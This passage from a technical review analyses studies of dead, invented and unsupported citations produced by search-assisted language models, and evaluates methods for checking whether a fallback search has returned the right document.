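Suzgun and colleagues came closest to testing a search for a missing target when they changed one detail in questions about real events. One article described the nine people who died in an avalanche, and the altered question asked about the six survivors. The right response was to reject the premise or recover the true facts, and the options included "insufficient information". The four chatbots tested this way had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. A wrong detail in a citation could mislead a search in the same way, but the event behind each question was real.

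The experiments on unanswerable questions removed the right answer, but their questions asked for facts rather than documents. To measure f for papers, a researcher could add invented titles to a benchmark like Rao and Callison-Burch's and count how often the model returns a paper for them.

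## Audits of the links that search-assisted models give

Researchers can check for invented links without knowing which document is right. They collect the links from many answers, request each one, and count how many fail to open. This audit covers far more links than a test with a known target, but it cannot show whether a page that opens is the right one.

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published an audit of ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used answers that other researchers had collected for DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. Their program extracted every web address from the text of the answers, tested whether it opened, and used the Wayback Machine to separate stale addresses from hallucinated ones.

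| System | Links | Dead | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
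| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Between 3% and 13% of the links were hallucinated, and between 5% and 18% did not open. Rao and colleagues report auditing 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger number probably includes some of the 13 systems in the benchmark that they left out of the analysis. Three of those had a hallucination rate of 100%, and they were excluded because their links suggested that they had not searched the web.

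### Two deep research agents with very different rates

Two of the ten systems are deep research agents, which run many searches in sequence and write a long report. Together they hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may compound over many steps of searching and writing.

However, the pooled figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 73% of the two agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for the simpler systems. Google's agent also did much worse than Google's simpler systems, while OpenAI's agent did better than all four of OpenAI's simpler systems. Because the two agents differ so much, their results are weak evidence about deep research agents in general. The 11,309 links from Google's agent also come from only about 100 reports, so they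 are less independent than the significance tests assume.

The four simpler OpenAI systems produced about 109 dead links between them, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the addresses did not come from search results. But a model that wrote addresses from memory should sometimes name a page that once existed, so memory alone does not explain the lack of copies very well. A technical fault might explain it better. For example, if the program extracted an address with a stray character or a tracking tag attached, the archive lookup could miss a copy saved under the clean address.

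### Dead links by field

Rao and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 questions from ExpertQA, a collection written by experts in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links they collected, 8.2% were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. It varied more for individual models. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine, where the rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini were 7.1% and 5.3%.

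Rao and colleagues took these links from the source data that providers return alongside an answer, so most of the addresses came from the search tool rather than the model. The figures for each field therefore show how often search tools return dead pages, but Rao and colleagues do not break them down into stale and hallucinated links. The figures suggest that a fallback search will sometimes return an address that doesn't open, even if the model copies every address perfectly, and that this may happen more often in medicine.

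GPT-5.1's rate also depends on how one counts links to the discussion site Reddit, which made up 18% of the model's links. Reddit limits automated requests, so Rao and colleagues checked some of these links by hand and then counted all of them as live. This gave a rate of 8.5%, which would be 10.4% without the Reddit links.

### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, but there are errors in both directions. Gaps in the archive raise the rates by making some stale addresses look hallucinated. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but elsewhere they give the archive's incomplete coverage as a reason why the rates are too low. The archive could lower the rates only if it held a copy of an address that the model invented, which should be rare.

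The table allows a rough test of how much the gaps could matter. Suppose the archive holds a share c of the dead pages that once existed. The true stale rate is then the measured stale rate divided by c, and the hallucination rate falls to zero when

c = stale rate ÷ dead rate.

The archive held about 61% (5.2 ÷ 8.5) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's dead links. All of those dead links could once have been real pages if the archive missed the other 39%. The share is about 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 65% for OpenAI's agent. For Google's agent it is 28%, so the archive would need to be missing nearly three quarters of the dead pages. This is strong evidence that Google's agent invented addresses, but gaps in the archive could explain much of the low rates of seemingly invented addresses for the Claude models and OpenAI's agent.

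The program also counted an address as dead if the connection failed. When Rao and colleagues reopened a sample of the ExpertQA links in a real browser, 52% of those with failed connections were on working sites. A live page that the program marked as dead would count as hallucinated if it had no archived copy.

Other errors push the rates down. One comes from leaving out "forbidden" responses. Of the pages that gave this response, Rao and colleagues classed 99.7% as not dead in the browser test. For 84% of them, though, the browser met a paywall or a block, which shows that the site was working but not that the page existed, since an invented address on the same site might meet the same block.

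Scholarly links are the most exposed to this problem. Between 7% and 17% of the ExpertQA links, depending on the model, returned a forbidden response, and most of these responses came from academic publishers and ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented ResearchGate link. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a search tool and a page reader, wrote that cameras can count the passengers on a bus and cited a page that did not exist, though its address had a long number and a title in the site's usual format. The audit's program would not have counted this address as dead if ResearchGate had refused the request.

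Sites that return a success code for missing pages also lower the measured rates. In October 2026, Zhang requested a random, meaningless address on each of 1,507 sites (*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 2026). Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned a success code, and some of those served their homepage or a list of articles, which reads like a normal page. If invented addresses fell on similar sites, a status check would miss about one in eight of them, and the corrected rate for the simpler systems would be about 5.5% instead of 4.8%.

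Nobody has measured the net effect of these errors for the links in the audit, so it is safer to treat the rates as rough estimates than as minimums. For links to papers, the blocked publishers are probably the largest unknown.

### Newer models

The ten systems in the table run on models from 2024 and 2025, which their providers have since replaced several times. Two audits from May 2026 cover later models, but neither separates stale links from hallucinated ones in the same way.

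*Verified Misguidance* tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in March and April 2026. Each model answered the same 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Between 2.1% and 15.5% of each model's citations led to a source that the researchers could not reach. The rate was above 14% for both Google models.

The researchers attribute these failures to pages and sites that had gone offline. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address on a domain that had closed months earlier. But an invented address would fail in the same way, so the rates do not measure how many addresses the models invented. Google's rate may also be high because Gemini can return its sources as redirecting addresses, and a failed redirect makes a live page look dead.

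Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web search. Some of the tasks came from DeepResearch Bench, as in the older audit. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of the links worked. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 link checks failed. Blocked pages counted as failures, so at most 6% of any of these models' links were dead, compared with 10% and 18% for the two older agents.

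This looks like a real improvement, but some of it may come from differences in method. Onweller and colleagues ran all the models in their own agent, while the older audit tested finished products. They also used a page reader that can run scripts, which opens some pages that a simple request cannot. They scored a link once for each claim that cited it, so a working link cited ten times in a report counted ten times.

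### Links that open but do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each page was on the same subject as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. The table gives the range across each provider's models.

| Models | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (5 models) | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
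| OpenAI (4 models) | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
| Google (2 models) | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open models (3 models) | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

The gap between relevance and support was clearest for GPT-5.4. After rounding, 100% of its links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the facts they were cited for. A program that checked only whether each page opened and covered the claim's subject would have accepted nearly all of these citations.

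The scoring probably understates how well the citations support the claims. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation. Models often cite this way, but a writer may also mean the source to cover only the last sentence. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it scored the claim as unsupported. The samples may also be small. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 tasks, but every success rate they report is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model attempted 30.

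*Verified Misguidance* used a different method and found a similar problem. The researchers could fetch 58.3% of the distinct addresses, and they had a language model compare 761,495 citations with the pages. In 30.6% of cases, the page did not support the sentence that cited it, usually because it did not contain the claim at all. 27.1% of the citations pointed to a type of source that the researchers considered unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

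Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

Part of that contrast may come from how the researchers matched sentences to sources. Anthropic and Google return the exact passage each citation covers. For the other providers, the researchers took about two sentences around each citation mark, which can include text the source was not meant to support. The extra text would raise the failure rates for OpenAI and xAI, which were the highest. However, Onweller and colleagues treated all the models alike, and Anthropic's models generally did better than OpenAI's in their study too.

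### More searching, less accurate citations

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its tools, from 2 to 150. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Accuracy fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues conclude that as the models collect more sources, they lose track of which claim came from which source.

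That explanation is plausible, but the percentages in the first row may come from very few citations. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and Opus 4.6's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. The agents may also have written longer reports after more searches, with more sentences between citations. The program would then have matched more sentences to the wrong sources.

Li and colleagues found better results from agents that search a lot. In July 2025 they compared OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents with models limited to five tool calls. The cited page matched the statement 79% of the time for OpenAI's agent and 31% for o3, the model it runs on. The rate was 73% for Google's agent and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents are finished products with their own methods for writing reports, so their design may matter more than the number of searches.

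A fallback search looks for a single paper and should need only a few calls, so the drop in accuracy over 150 calls matters little here. The steady rate of working links is more relevant because it suggests that a developer can allow a few extra searches without getting many more dead links.

### Models that do not search

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They report that the share of answers involving a search has risen over time on all four services. It was still low overall, at about 6% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude, though many everyday requests do not need a search.

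The models also differed greatly in how often they searched the web when given identical requests. Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 opening messages from real conversations to four models through their developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 58%, Grok-4.3 to 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 83%.

The models' standing instructions explained only part of the difference in how often they searched. OpenAI's o4-mini ran a web search on 634 of the 1,000 messages with its own instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat ran one on 140 with its own instructions and on only 169 with o4-mini's. A developer who changes models but keeps the same prompt could therefore see a large change in how often the program searches.

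A model is less likely to skip the search when the request is plainly to look something up. In Rao and Callison-Burch's earlier test, models asked to find a paper's reference details searched for 97.4% of the entries. At that rate, they would still skip the search for about one request in 40. The providers' interfaces record each search, so a program can reject any web address given without one.

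### A vendor's count of 16 million links

The largest audit comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. *New Study* (Law, 2025) reports that 2.38% of the addresses ChatGPT cited returned a 404, the code for a missing page. The rate was 0.87% for Perplexity, 0.86% for Gemini and 0.54% for Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 0.84% for pages among Google's top 20 results.

These rates are much lower than those in the academic audits, mainly because Ahrefs could count only some of the broken links. It had a status only for addresses already in its database of crawled pages, which covered 65% of the total. Law points out that an invented address would usually be missing from that database. The count also leaves out failures other than a 404, such as a server that no longer responds.

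Ahrefs made a second count from visits to websites that use its analytics software. About 1.01% of the addresses people reached from ChatGPT looked like missing pages, compared with 0.15% for Google. The count covers only links that someone clicked, and pages count as missing only if their titles contain "404" or "not found". The two counts are useful mainly for their scale and the comparison with Google, which suggests that ChatGPT sent people to missing pages more often than ordinary search did.

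### Ordinary citations and the requests that reach a fallback

All of these audits sample links from answers to general questions, where the model can cite another page on the same subject if one is hard to find. In *Verified Misguidance*, 29% of the citations went to blogs and social media and 21% to companies' pages, but only 9% to research papers. A fallback search has to find a particular document, so the model can't substitute another source.

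The rate of invented addresses could be higher in a fallback search, because the model will more often have no good result to copy. It could also be lower, because the model has to write only one address, whereas Google's agent wrote about 113 per report. The audits don't show which, because none of them grouped links by how hard the source was to find.

The audits also count a link as working if it leads to a real but wrong document. In the earlier hypothetical example, 3,600 of the 5,520 results at the last step were right, or 65%. If 5% of the 5,520 were invented addresses and a liveness check removed all 276, the share of right results would rise to only 69% (3,600 of 5,244). If 13% were invented, the rate for the worst system in the audit by Rao and colleagues, the share would rise to 75%. The remaining quarter would be pages that open but are not the paper the program asked for.

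## Tests of checks run on what the search returns

Researchers have tested liveness checks and identity checks, mostly on citations written by models or authors rather than on documents returned by a fallback search. Checking either one involves comparing titles, authors and years in much the same way. However, most of these checkers can look a citation up in databases, while a fallback search runs only after the databases have failed to find the document.

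### Letting a model test its own links

Rao and colleagues turned the procedure from their audit into a small program, urlhealth, that a model can call while it writes. The program requests an address and labels it live if it opens. If the request returns a 404, the program labels the address dead when the Wayback Machine has a copy and likely hallucinated when it doesn't. It labels the address unknown after any other response.

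The researchers gave urlhealth to three models with web search and asked them 435 of the ExpertQA questions. With it, the models could test their links, replace bad ones and test again. The share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those final figures leave out the unknown addresses, which made up about 10% of Gemini's links and 20% of the other two models' links. Most of them are on sites that refuse automated requests. The researchers opened 600 unknown addresses from an earlier run in a real browser and found that 32% loaded normally, 57% led to a paywall or another block, and 11% were dead. If the same shares apply here, urlhealth missed dead links that made up another 1% to 2% of each model's links, which is more than the share it confirmed as dead.

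A general-purpose checker has no good way to handle these addresses, since rejecting them all would discard many real papers on publishers' sites. Rejecting them is easier to justify in a fallback search for full texts, because the program has to download the file to use it, whether or not the page exists.

A weaker model, gpt-5-nano, called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. 48 hallucinated addresses remained, some after as many as 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the model's final links did not work. A pipeline can avoid this by running the check itself and discarding flagged addresses, instead of relying on the model to act on warnings.

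In a fallback search, letting the model replace a dead link also carries the risk that it will link to the wrong document. If its address for the nitrate paper is dead, the model may offer a working address for the 2014 study of the next county instead. The program would have caught the dead link, but a liveness check will accept the replacement. Rao and colleagues measured only whether the new links opened, so their results don't show how often this happens.

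They also overstate what checking the address can catch. They write that it would detect all five kinds of fabrication identified in a published analysis of 100 false citations from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. But one kind, which accounts for 4 of the 100, is a real identifier attached to the wrong paper, so the address opens normally.

### Fetching the publisher's record

A program can check a paper's identity without relying on a model's account of it by fetching the publisher's record. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib to do this and tried it on the reference entries from their test of 931 papers. It queries a server running software from Zotero, a free reference manager, and falls back on Crossref. A DOI or arXiv number leads to exactly one record, but a title search returns a list of candidates that clibib ranks by shared words, a method the researchers describe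 as unreliable.

They compared two ways of using clibib. In the combined version, the model searched the web, called clibib and wrote the entry in one process. In the separate version, the model wrote the entry first, the program then fetched the record for it, and the model only had to reconcile the two.

The separate version raised the share of fully correct entries across the three models from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. The combined version introduced errors into 4.8% of such fields. Google's interface did not allow the combined version, so it ran with only the other two models. With it, 69.2% of GPT-5's entries and 70.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were fully correct.

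Separating the steps probably helps, since comparing two entries is simpler than searching and revising at once. But the model in the combined version also had to find the paper's DOI or address itself, whereas the lookup in the separate version took it from the benchmark's data on the paper, according to the published algorithm. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better query, which a fallback search would not have.

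Even with that advantage, the revision corrected only 2 of the 14 entries that described entirely the wrong paper, probably because of the instructions. If the entry's title differed from the record's, the model was to assume that the database had returned the wrong paper and keep its own entry. A fallback search should instead treat a mismatch as a reason to reject the result.

clibib found no record in 11.1% of the lookups that the models made, although every paper came from a prominent journal or conference. It would fail more often on papers that reach a last-resort search, because it draws on the same kinds of database that the pipeline has already tried. It could still help when the web search turns up a DOI that the citation lacked. The program could then fetch the record for that DOI and compare it with the citation.

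### Comparing a candidate with the citation

If there is no authoritative record, the program must compare the citation with whatever the search found. *CiteCheck* looks for the closest real publication in the databases, ending with a web search by GPT-5.4, and then Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores how well the citation agrees with that publication, from 0 to 10. The model has both sets of details in its context, so it doesn't have to recall whether the paper exists. If an identifier or a web search leads to a paper with a dissimilar title, the model reviews the case again, because it tends to give a matching identifier too much weight.

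The test began with 982 real physics citations. The researchers left 356 unchanged, had GPT-4o-mini alter details such as the year or an author's name in 300, and had it rewrite the other 326 to cite papers that do not exist. They used 190 of the 982 to set the score thresholds and the remaining 792 for the test.

The results are F1 scores, which fall when a checker misses cases or raises false alarms. Averaged over the three groups (macro-F1), CiteCheck scored 88.7. Models that searched the web and judged the citation directly scored 73.1 to 81.2, or 77.4 to 82.9 with worked examples in the prompt. Without search, no model scored above 73.7.

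The researchers do not report how often each system accepted an invented reference or rejected a real one, but the F1 for invented references limits the total. If c is the number caught, a the number accepted and r the number of real papers wrongly called invented, then

F1 = 2c / (2c + a + r).

If the test set has the same mix as the full set, it should contain about 263 invented references. CiteCheck's F1 of 98.3 for this group then implies about 9 errors, counting both invented references it missed and other references it wrongly labeled as invented. The best direct judge, Sonnet 4.6 with search and examples, scored 94.3, which implies about 30 errors. GPT-5.4 with search but no examples scored 83.9, which implies between 73 and 101.

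Much of this result depended on the comparison. The search for a candidate ended in "not found" for only 195 of the 982 citations, although 326 were invented. For at least 131 of the invented ones (40%), it therefore returned a real publication that the comparison then had to reject. Some of those publications came from databases, so the 40% does not measure how often the web search alone returns something when the cited document does not exist.

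The web search still helped. Without it, the macro-F1 fell to 81.7, and the F1 for invented references fell to 93.3, or about 35 errors. This was probably because the program could no longer find some real papers and called them invented.

CiteCheck's thresholds would be far too loose for deciding whether to accept what a fallback search returns. It calls a reference invented only if the score is below 1.25, and treats a score from 1.25 to 7.25 as a real paper with wrong details. But under the scoring instructions, a citation that describes a different paper or is badly corrupted gets a 2 or 3. If the model gave the 2014 study a 3, CiteCheck would label it as the nitrate paper with some citation mistakes. The low threshold worked in the test because the invented references were so unlike real ones. The prompt that produced them required a new title with at least one made-up name, new authors,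 and a year that was off by three to eight.

### Checkers that look things up themselves

Another approach is to give the model lookup tools and let it decide whether a reference is real. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested this on 2,526 reference entries, some genuine and others with one of 14 kinds of fault, ranging from invented papers to real ones with the wrong authors or conference. The table shows results for the 1,119 entries in the main public part. The tool bibtex-updater is the researchers' own rule-based checker, which compares entries with databases.

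| Checker | Faulty entries flagged | Real entries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without tools | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, free to call bibtex-updater | 99% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1 without tools | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1, free to search three databases | 97% | 48% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82% | 5% |
| bibtex-updater first, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

With tools, the models caught nearly every faulty entry but also flagged almost half of the real ones. Kim and colleagues say these false alarms occurred because the models tended to flag an entry as soon as one database returned no match, even though real papers are often missing from some databases.

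In the last row, the model received only the entries that bibtex-updater could not settle, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 4%. The researchers developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound. On a separate public part of the benchmark, the false-alarm rate was about two percentage points higher.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how many references are faulty. If 2% are, about one in 22 flags from Sonnet 4.6 with its tool would be right, compared with about one in three from the two-step version. The share of faulty references is higher in a fallback search. If a fifth of its requests were for invented papers, about 36% of the flags from Sonnet 4.6 with its tool would be right, compared with about 87% from the two-step version. However, the real papers it is asked to find are the ones that databases lack, so a checker that relies on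 databases would wrongly flag a larger share of real papers than it did in the test.

Papers that a model cannot recall cause a related problem. GPT-5.1 without tools wrongly flagged 75.9% of real entries for papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% for the older ones. A model that judges an obscure paper partly by whether it seems familiar would make the same mistake.

The hardest faults for almost every model to detect were swapped authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. False finds often have these faults, but a program that has the document can compare the words directly.

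### From generated to real references

Tests with generated fakes can be a misleading guide to how a checker will do on references from actual manuscripts. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran the same systems on a generated set and a real-world set. The generated set has 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes made by changing titles, authors and other details. The real-world set has 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones from papers and preprints. GPTZero is a commercial detection service.

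| System | Fakes accepted, generated set | Fakes accepted, real-world set | Real references rejected, generated set | Real references rejected, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 22% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 25% | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 25% | 94% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 28% | 28% | 17% | 47% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 3% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 rejected no genuine references in the generated set, but it rejected 1,379 of 2,889 in the real-world set, and its F1 fell from 0.955 to 0.331. A likely reason is that the genuine references in the generated set came from clean database entries, while those in manuscripts have abbreviations, missing details and odd formatting. Citations that reach a fallback search are probably even messier.

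For some systems, the fall in F1 overstates how much worse they did on the real-world set. Fakes made up 41% of the generated set but 14% of the real-world set, and the same rate of false alarms lowers F1 more when fakes are rarer. Gemini 3 Pro missed fakes and raised false alarms at nearly the same rates in both sets, yet its F1 fell from 0.769 to 0.571. The F1 of CiteAudit's own system fell from 0.959 to 0.838. It would have fallen to about 0.88 with unchanged error rates, so the lower share of fakes accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop.

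CiteAudit's system searches Google, reads the top pages and compares them with the reference. It checks Google Scholar and publishers' records only if that fails. Its advantage over the general models may come partly from always searching. Shi and colleagues observed the general models through their public websites and found that they did not reliably search even when explicitly told to.

### Why the authors matter more than the title

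Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a free checker on the 100 false citations from NeurIPS papers. The checker looks for the closest match in Semantic Scholar and computes a score out of 100:

score = 0.60 × title similarity + 0.25 × author similarity + 0.15 × journal similarity.

It labels a citation "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. It labeled 66 of the fakes "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified".

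The titles did little to distinguish fake citations from real ones. The fakes' titles had an average similarity to a real title of 62 out of 100, compared with 8 for the authors, where the checker could read them. But the formula gives the title most of the weight, so a citation with a perfect title match scores at least 60 even if nothing else matches. If the checker cannot read the authors or the journal, it substitutes the title's score. Two of the six fakes that passed had no readable authors, so the title determined most or all of their scores.

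Checking the authors matters even more in a fallback search, which usually starts from a title and will tend to return pages with similar titles. A missing author list should count as a failed check. But Neralla and colleagues used only fakes, so their test does not show how many real papers a stricter rule on authors would reject.

In a much smaller test in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) prompted ordinary chatbots to check first whether each reference exists, then whether its details match the record. Of 100 citations from student dissertations, 10 were invented. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10, and Gemini 3.5 Flash missed one, whose title was close to that of a real paper. With only 10 cases, even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%. Ali and Elawady do not report how many real references the chatbots flagged, and they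 advise reviewing every flag manually instead of rejecting flagged references automatically.

Conferences have also had people check flagged references. For its 2026 meeting, the large machine learning conference ICLR ran an automated checker that used bibliographic databases and a web search (ICLR, 2026). The organisers describe its false positive rate as "significant" but give no figure. For example, it flagged a real paper because the authors had translated its title into English. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference before the conference could reject it, and authors could appeal. ACL, a conference on language technology, also had experts confirm each flag when it found over 100 accepted papers with references to nonexistent work.

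### One search result, step by step

Suppose the citation for the nitrate paper gives two authors, Ortega and Lindqvist, and the year 2011. The database searches have failed, and the model has returned an address with the "found" field set to true. The program can check the result in three steps, and it returns "not found" if any step fails.

The first check opens the address and downloads the file. This removes most invented and dead addresses but lets through some error pages and every wrong document that opens.

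Next, the program compares the title, authors and year with the citation. It should read them from the downloaded file, not from the model's answer. The 2014 study could pass a loose title test such as DeepSciVerify's, but its authors and year don't match the citation. Correction notices and drafts by the same authors can still pass, especially if the program allows the year to differ by one.

Finally, it checks that the file is the full document. It should have a body and a list of references, and its length should roughly match the page range if the citation gives one. This removes abstract pages and most correction notices, but a complete draft would still pass.

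The table applies these steps to six possible results, with one year's leeway on the date.

| What the model returned | Opens | Title, authors and year match | Full document | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented file name on the journal's site | No | – | – | "Not found" |
| The 2014 study of the next county | Yes | No | – | "Not found" |
| The journal's abstract page | Yes | Yes | No | "Not found", but the paper exists |
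| A one-page correction from 2012 | Yes | Yes | No | "Not found" |
| A complete draft from 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted, possibly with different numbers |
| A library's scan of the right paper, with no readable text | Yes | Nothing to compare | – | "Not found", a missed find |

The program should record which step failed instead of storing "not found" for every failure. An abstract page shows that the paper exists, and a scan needs only software that can read text from images.

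### What a strict match costs

If the program required the exact year, it would reject the draft, but it would also reject a correct article that appeared online in December 2010 and in print in 2011. Any stricter rule would reject some correct articles in this way.

When Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the first author's surname, the models' entries were right 90.7% of the time. When they checked every author's surname, the figure fell to 79.6%. Of the entries that failed only the stricter test, 33% had a shortened author list and 27% differed only in how a name was written, for example with or without an accent. A program that required an exact match would reject the right paper in these cases. Similarly, 13.9% of titles were only partly right, mostly because of small differences in form.

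Small losses at each step also add up. If each of the three steps independently rejects 5% of the right documents, together they reject about 14%. In the earlier invented example, where the search returned 3,600 right documents, the program would lose about 510 of them.

That loss is usually acceptable for a citation checker, which can recover part of it by sending a person the results that fail only one comparison, such as a paper with the right title and authors but a year off by two.

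## False sources already on the web

A search can go wrong even when the model reports its results accurately, because some of the pages it finds contain false information. Usually, someone cites an invented work in a paper, search engines index that paper, and a later search for the invented title finds the citation. A model may then conclude that the work exists.

A manuscript submitted to a journal that the education researcher Ben Williamson edits credited him with "Education governance and datafication", a paper he had never written. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he describes searching Google for the title and finding it again, this time with a page range in a different journal and with Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he had written other work, as co-author.

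*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Tay, follows what appears to be the same reference, which by then had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it. ChatGPT answered confidently that the paper existed, but its source was a page from another journal that had cited the nonexistent paper. The paid version, which reasons before it answers, sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post exposing it, but the answer changed with the wording of the prompt. These few attempts show that a search can mislead a model in this way, but not how often this happens.

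### How a mention becomes a record

When Google Scholar finds a reference that it cannot match to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "CITATION". These entries are useful for real works that exist only in print, but an invented paper can also get one, along with a citation count. Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a model will rarely retrieve the entry itself, but Tay describes how such records spread to library catalogues and reference managers.

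OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create entries for invented papers. A retrieval cascade that queries them for such a paper will therefore correctly find nothing, and then pass the title to the web search, the only step that can find pages citing the paper.

A program that screens for fake references may accept an online mention of one as proof that the paper exists. A program that needs the full text is safer, since there is no paper to download. But the model might instead return a paper that cites the fake, with the invented title, authors and year in its reference list. A program that looks for these details anywhere in the text would accept that paper, so it should check the title page only.

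A high citation count is weak evidence that a paper exists, because authors copy references from one another. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) is about a made-up article that had been cited almost 400 times five years before ChatGPT appeared.

A search index can also match an invented reference to a real paper. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited his work. He did not recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. A reader who followed such a link would find a real document and might not notice that the reference was wrong.

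### How many false references are in print

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked about 111 million citations from 2.5 million papers for nonexistent references. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in the social sciences and law) and a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central articles.

Their program searched for each cited title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were probably not academic works, and the program extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search. This left 1.54% unmatched, which the program looked up in Google Scholar.

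Some references always remain unmatched, for instance because a title is garbled or no database covers the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess above it as fake. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose sharply in 2023, with the steepest growth from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

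The baseline matters because many apparent fakes have ordinary causes. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes references with the right authors, journal, volume and pages but a substantially different title. The investigators contacted some of the researchers involved and found that the causes included errors in reference software. A test that compares only titles would count these references as nonexistent, but subtracting the baseline removes them from the count if they are no more common than before.

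Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in the four archives in 2025. The number is less precise than it looks, because their data end in August and they assumed the trend continued. About 64% of their estimate for August comes from PubMed Central, where they seem to have scaled up from the 10% sample.

### The rule about repeated citations

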